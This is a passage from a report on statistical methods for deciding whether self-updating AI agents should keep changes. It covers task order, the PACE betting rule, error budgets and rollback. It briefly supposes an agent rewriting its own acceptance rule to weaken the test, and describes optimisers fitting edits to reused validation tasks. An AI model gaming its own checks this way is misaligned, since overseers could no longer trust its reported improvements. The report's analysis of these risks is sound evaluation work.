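The 24 cases also aren't independent, because both memory methods share the same 12 baselines. In one group, the memoryless agent's three runs happened to have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so both methods looked far more variable by comparison. The pattern was weaker with two other models. ReasoningBank raised the standard deviation in seven of 12 cases with GPT-OSS-120B and in five of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Memory may often increase variation, but the evidence that it generally does is weak.

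The effect of task order was larger. On WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent without memory solved 54.8%. ReasoningBank scored 56.3% in the default easy-to-hard order, a gain of 1.5 points, but 49.8% and 50.7% in two shuffled orders, about 4.5 points below the no-memory agent on average. The gain could be due to chance (p = 0.23, or 0.07 after three more runs), but the losses are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

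Order didn't matter everywhere. On a related benchmark with visual tasks, ReasoningBank did slightly better in both shuffled orders than in the default one. Ye and colleagues' six shuffled runs on WebArena used only two orders. For a claim about shuffled orders in general, the unit of analysis is the order, so the sample size is two. The comparison also relies on the memoryless agent's results in the default order. Running that agent in the shuffled orders would have been a useful check, because a new order could affect even an agent without memory if earlier tasks leave changes on the websites.

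### Randomising or balancing the order

The simplest remedy is to draw a new random task order for each run and give it to both the updating agent and its frozen control. Comparing the two then removes any effect of order that they share. The effect of order on learning becomes part of τ, and the average result applies to typical orders instead of a single arbitrary one.

Using many orders once each is usually better than repeating a few orders several times. Suppose order contributes a variance of 9 to the result and everything else contributes 17. Six runs split evenly between two orders have a standard error of √(9/2 + 17/6), or 2.7 points, while using a different order for each run lowers it to √(9/6 + 17/6), or 2.1 points. However, an evaluator who wants to measure the effect of order separately has to repeat at least some orders.

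With only a few runs, random orders can be lopsided by chance, and an evaluator can balance them instead. Suppose the coding agent's tasks fall into four groups: failing tests (A), database changes (B), page layout (C) and documentation (D). Four runs could use these orders:

| Run | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
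| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each group appears once in every position and comes directly after every other group once, so no group benefits overall from coming late, when the agent has more experience, or from always following a particularly useful group. Within each group, the evaluator can shuffle the tasks at random, perhaps keeping a similar mix of easy and hard tasks in each stretch to avoid an accidental curriculum.

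If one task depends on another, such as a forecast that needs data an earlier task cleaned, the evaluator should keep the two in sequence and move them together. If the real work always arrives in a particular order, such as from easy to hard when a new team starts, the operator should keep the default order, because the operator needs to know whether the update helps in that order.

### What two complete runs can show

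Xia and colleagues repeated every RRSI evolution from the beginning, which is unusual. After evolving one harness each for coding, office work and engineering design, they evolved a second for each with the same starting point, tasks and budget. The table compares the scores.

| Benchmark | Original harness | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (used to evolve) | 74.2 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
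| SWE-bench Verified | 82.0 | 83.8 | 83.4 |
| Harvey LAB, legal work (used to evolve) | 89.4 | 90.5 | 90.8 |
| Harvey LAB, tasks held out | 86.9 | 89.2 | 88.8 |
| JobBench | 36.0 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| GDPval | 48.8 | 52.3 | 51.7 |
| APEX-Agents | 34.2 | 37.9 | 38.2 |
| EngDesign (used to evolve) | 50.0 | 54.9 | 54.3 |
| Frontier-Eng | 17.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |

The two runs differ by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench and by at most 0.6 anywhere else. Both beat the original harness on every set of tasks, including the six not used in the evolution. The first results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, although both runs are compared with the same baseline scores.

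The close agreement is weaker evidence that τ is small. Zeng and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench, and with that much variation, two single scores would land within 1.8 points of each other about a quarter of the time. The nine rows also come from only three pairs of harnesses, so they aren't nine separate repetitions. Whatever the value of τ, luck must have made some of the agreement closer. On APEX-Agents, the agent attempted each of 480 tasks once, and chance in those attempts alone would usually shift the difference by a point or two, but the actual difference was 0.3.

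RRSI's results may still vary less than those of other methods because it is selective about which edits it accepts. It measures the noise in advance, gives no credit on coding tasks for a small gain in score alone, and rejects edits that cost too much for what they add. In the first office-work run, it accepted only four of 32 candidate edits. With fewer changes, there are fewer chances for something to go wrong, so its results should stay closer together.

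Two runs are least useful for detecting rare failures. If one run in five produced a harmful harness, two runs would both succeed 64% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 78% after two successes in two runs and 31% after eight in eight.

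## When should an agent keep a change it has made?

Most updating loops test a changed agent on a small set of tasks and keep the change if the score went up. *WikiSkill* (2026), which builds skills from an agent's experience, installs a new set of skills whenever it beats the best validation score so far.

### One small test, used many times

Suppose a change makes no difference to a coding agent's ability, and the old and new versions get different results on 10 of 40 test tasks. The new version will win more than five of those ten by luck 38% of the time. If the agent tests 20 such changes, retesting both versions each time, and keeps every new version that wins more than half of the tasks where results differ, it will keep seven or eight of them on average.

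Statisticians call this multiple testing. A stricter test reduces the problem without removing it. If a test accepts only 5% of useless changes, the chance that it accepts at least one of 20 is still 64%. WikiSkill's rule would accept only two or three of the 20, because each has to beat the highest score that luck has produced so far. A real improvement also has to beat that score, so the rule can reject changes that help.

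Reusing the same tasks also lets the agent tailor its changes to them. In *VERSE*, the optimiser learns which validation tasks its latest edit fixed or broke, and whether each result held on a rerun. The rerun filters out some luck, but the feedback also gives the optimiser more information about the test. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026), which evolves harnesses for answering questions about videos, found that 54% of a validation advantage carried over to new questions when the optimiser couldn't see the validation questions, and 30% when it had the richest feedback.

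Regulators have faced a related problem with medical software, where a series of individually reasonable approvals can let quality gradually decline. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules that didn't control the error rate.

### Betting on paired trials

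ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, replaces the usual rule with a betting game:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. Give the old and new versions the same task.
3. If both succeed or both fail, ignore the result.
4. Otherwise, bet half of the current wealth on the new version. Wealth is multiplied by 1.5 if the new version was the one that succeeded, and by 0.5 if it was the old one.
5. Install the change as soon as wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05.
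6. Reject the change if the tasks run out first.

If the new version is no better, it wins at most half of the untied pairs, so the bets are fair at best and wealth doesn't grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This bound, called Ville's inequality, holds however often the gambler checks their wealth, so the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

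Eight straight wins are enough to keep the change. Each win multiplies wealth by 1.5, so wealth reaches 25.6 after eight wins, while the 17.1 reached after seven is below the threshold. Each loss halves wealth, so a new version with two losses needs 11 wins.

A win and a loss together leave the gambler with 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original wealth, so a version that wins slightly more often than it loses will usually go broke. Wealth tends to grow only if the new version's share of wins, p, satisfies:

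p log 1.5 + (1 − p) log 0.5 > 0

This requires p to be above about 63%. A change has an 11% chance of passing within 20 untied pairs if the true share is 60%, and a 53% chance if it is 75%. A useless change has a 2% chance.

A smaller bet loses less when a win and a loss cancel out, but it takes longer to build wealth. The last two columns give roughly how many untied pairs are needed for wealth to reach 20.

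| Bet | Straight wins needed | Wins needed for wealth to grow | Pairs if p is 60% | Pairs if p is 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 63% | Tends to shrink | 23 |
| 0.2 | 17 | 55% | 149 | 37 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 52.5% | 199 | 66 |

Wealth grows fastest when the bet is 2p − 1, where p is the probability that the version wins an untied pair. A bet of 0.5 therefore suits a version that wins 75% of untied pairs. An evaluator who doesn't know p can split the starting wealth among several bet sizes and add up the results.

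Suppose the coding agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with the testing skill and 52% without it, and the two copies' results have a correlation of 0.5. The copies' results will differ on about a quarter of tasks, and the copy with the skill will succeed on 66% of those. PACE would typically need almost 400 tasks to accept the skill with a bet of 0.5, and about 270 with a bet of 0.2. A team that can spare only 60 tasks would probably reject the skill, even though it adds 8 percentage points.

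### What happened in PACE's experiments

ZayxShawn tested the method on small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 3 billion parameters), mostly on grade-school mathematics. The agents could change only their prompts. Each decision used up to 40 questions, and a separate set of 120 was used to check whether the accepted changes had helped.

In one set of tests, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, so removing it was a known improvement. The table gives averages over five runs. A "false" change is one that didn't raise the score on the separate questions.

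| Model | Rule | Changes kept per run | False | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Keep if the score rose | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5B | Fixed-size paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3B | Keep if the score rose | 3.0 | 30% | 54 |
| 3B | Fixed-size paired test | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 |

PACE kept the one real improvement in every run and used about 18% fewer evaluations than the usual rule. But it kept only five changes per model, and zero errors in five decisions is compatible with a true error rate of up to 45%. The improvement was also very large. With a milder handicap, which left about 18 points to gain, PACE gained 14.

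In other tests, the agents' answers varied at random and no large improvement was available. The usual rule kept between 13 and 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of them were false. The smallest model lost 4.9 points, while the largest lost nothing. PACE and the other statistical rules each kept less than one change per run.

These results are good evidence against the usual rule, but they don't show that betting works much better than an ordinary paired test. They also don't show how PACE would perform with larger models, or with agents that change their tools and memory.

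### Fixed-size tests and fresh tasks

A fixed-size test sets the number of tasks in advance and looks at the result once. With ten untied pairs, a new version passes at the 5% level if it wins nine. In PACE, nine wins and one loss bring wealth to 19.2, just short of the target, unless the first eight pairs were all wins and wealth reached the target before the loss. The fixed-size test is therefore slightly more sensitive here, but the evaluator can't look at the result early. Applying the test after every untied pair would pass about 10% of useless changes within the first 20 pairs.

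Neither test can correct for the agent having already studied the questions. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore draw the test examples only after the candidate change is final. In one experiment, their system twice changed how it trained an image classifier, each time comparing the old and new versions on 25,000 examples drawn for that decision. After the first change, the new version did better on 3,941 examples and worse on 954, so the system kept the change. The second change had gained 0.43 points on the development images, but the new version did better on 401 test examples and worse on 405, so the system rejected it.

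Testing on new examples is quick for an image classifier, which took about half a minute to process each test, but slow for an agent that spends an hour on every task. New tasks can also share a flaw with the old ones, as Ding and colleagues found with the giveaway option in LiveMath.

### Controlling errors over a whole run

PACE limits the chance of error for each proposed change separately, so if an agent proposes 100 useless changes, PACE could accept up to five on average.

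To limit the chance of any error in the whole run to δ, Wu and colleagues give each test a smaller share of it. The k-th test gets:

αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]

These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the run lasts. With δ at 0.05, the first candidate must reach a wealth of 40 and the tenth must reach 2,200. At PACE's bet size, the first needs 10 straight wins and the tenth needs 19, compared with 8 in PACE.

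Wu and colleagues compared these rules in 2,000 simulated runs in which a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation. Keeping every change that did well in a short screening test led to at least one false change in 76.5% of runs. Dividing the error budget led to no false changes and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but needed 8.9 times as many evaluations. A plain 5% test for each candidate also led to no false changes and reached the same success rate, with slightly fewer evaluations.

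In a second set of simulations, the divided budget reduced the share of runs with a false change from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the false changes it prevented would have had no effect. The final results were worse because it also rejected more real improvements. For example, a candidate that won 55% of pairs had a 29% chance of passing at the 5% level, but less than a 5% chance under the divided budget if it was the tenth candidate.

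False-discovery control is a compromise that limits the average share of accepted changes that are useless, rather than the chance of any error. ZayxShawn tried one version. It missed the planted improvement entirely at a strict setting and captured only 41 of the 57 points when each test had 20 questions. These results come from three runs of one method, so other versions might do better.

Strict rules can reject many good changes. Cai and colleagues generated 288 harness changes for data-science problems, then checked them on separate tasks. By a rough estimate, 95 met the target of adding at least 5 points to the score through gains on tasks the agent had been failing, but the validation rule had accepted only two. Some of the 95 probably met the target by chance or made the agent worse on other tasks. But further runs confirmed that one rejected change had raised the overall score by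 at least 5.6 points.

Time is another obstacle. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent whose changes must all pass this kind of test, but Sengupta left the test for harness edits out of the live software experiments because it took too long.

### An agent that tests itself at night

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler procedure. The agent edits the model's weights rather than its harness, but the same procedure would work for a skill or a prompt.

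The agent, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, does simulated household tasks by day. At night it studies its record and tests edits to itself. Each test runs the edited and unedited versions on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds, and the system labels any difference within two standard errors as noise. The agent can then request one confirmation test on 256 reserved tasks. It is meant to keep the edit only if the failure it targeted has clearly become rarer and the share of completed tasks hasn't clearly fallen.

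On the second of four nights, the agent noticed that many of its replies hit the length limit before it had chosen an action. It ran 13 paired tests, and five clearly favoured its edits. Even if none of the edits had worked, 13 independent tests would have had about a 26% chance of producing at least one clearly favourable result, so such a result needed confirming. The confirmation showed 6.3 points fewer wasted steps, and the agent kept the edit.

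The agent kept no changes on the other three nights. On the fourth night, more tasks seemed to succeed in its practice tests, but the reserved tasks didn't confirm this, so it withdrew the edit.

Fan and colleagues then compared the edited and original agents on held-out tasks, with 48 new seeds per task. The edited agent completed 45.2% and the original 41.6%, a gain of 3.6 points with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2. Wasted steps fell by 6.4 points, almost the same drop as in the confirmation.

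The edited agent won only 57% of the untied pairs of episodes, so PACE with a bet of 0.5 would usually have rejected this edit. With a bet of 0.1, PACE would have needed roughly 1,300 paired episodes. The agent could detect the improvement with far fewer episodes because it measured wasted steps, which vary much less than success or failure on a whole task. This works only if improving the finer measure leads to more completed tasks, as it did here.

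The held-out result is strong evidence that this edit helped. It is weak evidence of how often the method would find another, since the agent kept one edit in a single series of four nights. The procedure also draws the tasks for every confirmation from the same 300 reserved tasks, so any two confirmations share at least 212 of them. Over many nights, the reserved tasks could become another overused test.

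### Why passing today doesn't settle later value

Even a perfect test of an update's present effect can miss its effect on later updates. Cai and colleagues prove this with a small example. An agent faces four equally common tasks and can solve one. Its first update lets it solve a second. The table shows its success rate in two possible worlds.

| | Before | After the first update | After later updates |
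|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| World 2 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

Both worlds have the same language model, the same first update and the same evidence available at that point. In World 1 the next change lets the agent solve a third task, while in World 2 no later change helps. An evaluator could not determine which world the agent is in from any test at the first step, however large.

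The update is still worth 25 points in both worlds, so the example isn't a reason to reject it. The example matters when an agent has to choose between two updates, since the one with the smaller gain today might lead to better updates later. The proof shows only that such cases can exist, not how common they are. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* found a similar mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further improvement, so it judges an agent partly by the scores of the versions descended from it.

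Updates can also make future test results less trustworthy. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) consider every predictor that an agent could reach by changing itself. They measure the size of this family by its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its members can label in every possible way. They prove that the agent can learn reliably from a limited sample, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the VC dimension has a fixed upper limit.

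Suppose an agent uses a polynomial to separate two kinds of points on a line, and raises the polynomial's degree whenever that improves the fit to the data it has. With no limit on the degree, it can eventually fit any pattern, including pure noise, so a good fit no longer shows that it has learned anything.

One proposed rule sets two conditions for keeping a change. The change must improve the validation score by more than a set margin, and the new version must belong to a family of limited size, chosen before anyone sees the validation data. Under this rule, the agent can reuse the same validation set for many decisions. The agent must not be able to rewrite the rule, because it might then accept a change that weakens the test.

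For a real harness, the theorem is more useful as a warning than as a way to choose a sample size. Limiting a prompt's length satisfies the theorem's condition by making the number of possible prompts finite. But with a limit of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, a standard bound would require about 2.3 million validation tasks to guarantee that every possible prompt's score was within 5 points of its true value. The theorem also assumes that the tasks are independent and come from a fixed source, and an agent's work can easily violate these assumptions.

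### Trial periods, later tests and rollback

No test today can settle how useful an update will be later, so an operator can install it provisionally. *From Memory to Skills* (2026) describes a system in which new skills start on probation. The system activates a skill if its reliability is high enough after sufficient use, and archives it if it keeps failing. Reliability is (passes + 1)/(trials + 2), so a skill with eight passes in ten trials scores 0.75.

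A skill's success rate doesn't measure what the skill contributed, because the agent might have done as well without it. The system also checks whether the lesson behind the skill has led to a gain, which is closer to what the operator needs to know. A fork, or a random choice of which teams get the skill, would provide a proper comparison during the trial.

The operator can then repeat the comparison later. For the coding agent, this could mean saving a copy without the testing skill at task 40 and giving both versions the same held-out probes after tasks 60, 80 and 100. Lin and colleagues tested saved copies of their trading agents this way at six checkpoints, which let them see gains disappear after later updates. The operator also needs to refresh the probes as the team's work changes. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points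 out that the usual methods of controlling errors over a series of approvals assume that the data come from the same source throughout.

Each time the operator retests a skill, a harmless one may look harmful by chance. If the operator ran ten independent tests and removed the skill whenever one looked bad at the 5% level, they would have about a 40% chance of deleting a harmless skill. A betting test that bets on the version without the skill keeps this chance to at most 5%, however many tests are run, if the operator removes the skill only when the accumulated wealth reaches 20 times its starting value.

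However, such a test can be slow to detect that a good skill has gone bad. Suppose each bet against the skill stakes 20% of the current wealth, and the skill wins 13 of the first 20 untied pairs. The wealth falls from 1 to about 0.2, and must then grow a hundredfold to trigger removal. Resetting the wealth to 1 at the start of each period solves this, as long as the operator divides α among the periods.

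Later tests can also protect particular abilities. *Self-Regression-Test* (Yi, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gives each skill about eight tests based on its past successes and failures, and runs them on every later edit. The tests check the steps the agent took as well as its answer. In one example, an edit improves how a skill ranks search results but drops a step that removes duplicates. The answers still look right on most inputs, but a test of the steps detects the omission. Depending on the test results, the system installs an edit, sends it back for repair or keeps the old version.

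Across four updating methods and three benchmarks, these tests raised accuracy on old tasks by 8.3 to 11.4 points and lowered accuracy on new tasks by 0.8 to 1.5 points. Tests fixed before the edit was seen let through 9% of harmful versions, compared with 24% for tests written to suit the proposed change. Yi and colleagues note that tests for individual skills can miss problems when several skills change at once. As with SkillBoost, old tests can also preserve outdated habits.

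*HarnessX* shows why an operator may need to roll back more than the latest change. Its rule rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve, and it saves a version to return to for every edit it installs. In one run, five similar edits in a row passed, but the sixth caused a 14% drop. *HarnessX* attributes this to interactions that had built up across the edits, each too small for the rule to detect. If so, removing only the sixth edit would leave the earlier interactions in place, and another similar edit could cause the same failure. The operator should therefore also test versions saved before the series began.

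Returning to an old version also discards any good updates made since, and Wu and colleagues point out that it can't recover the resources spent or the opportunities missed. Some systems keep part of what they learned. When WikiSkill rejects a set of skills, it restores the old ones but keeps its notes on the failed attempt, which may stop it from repeating the mistake.
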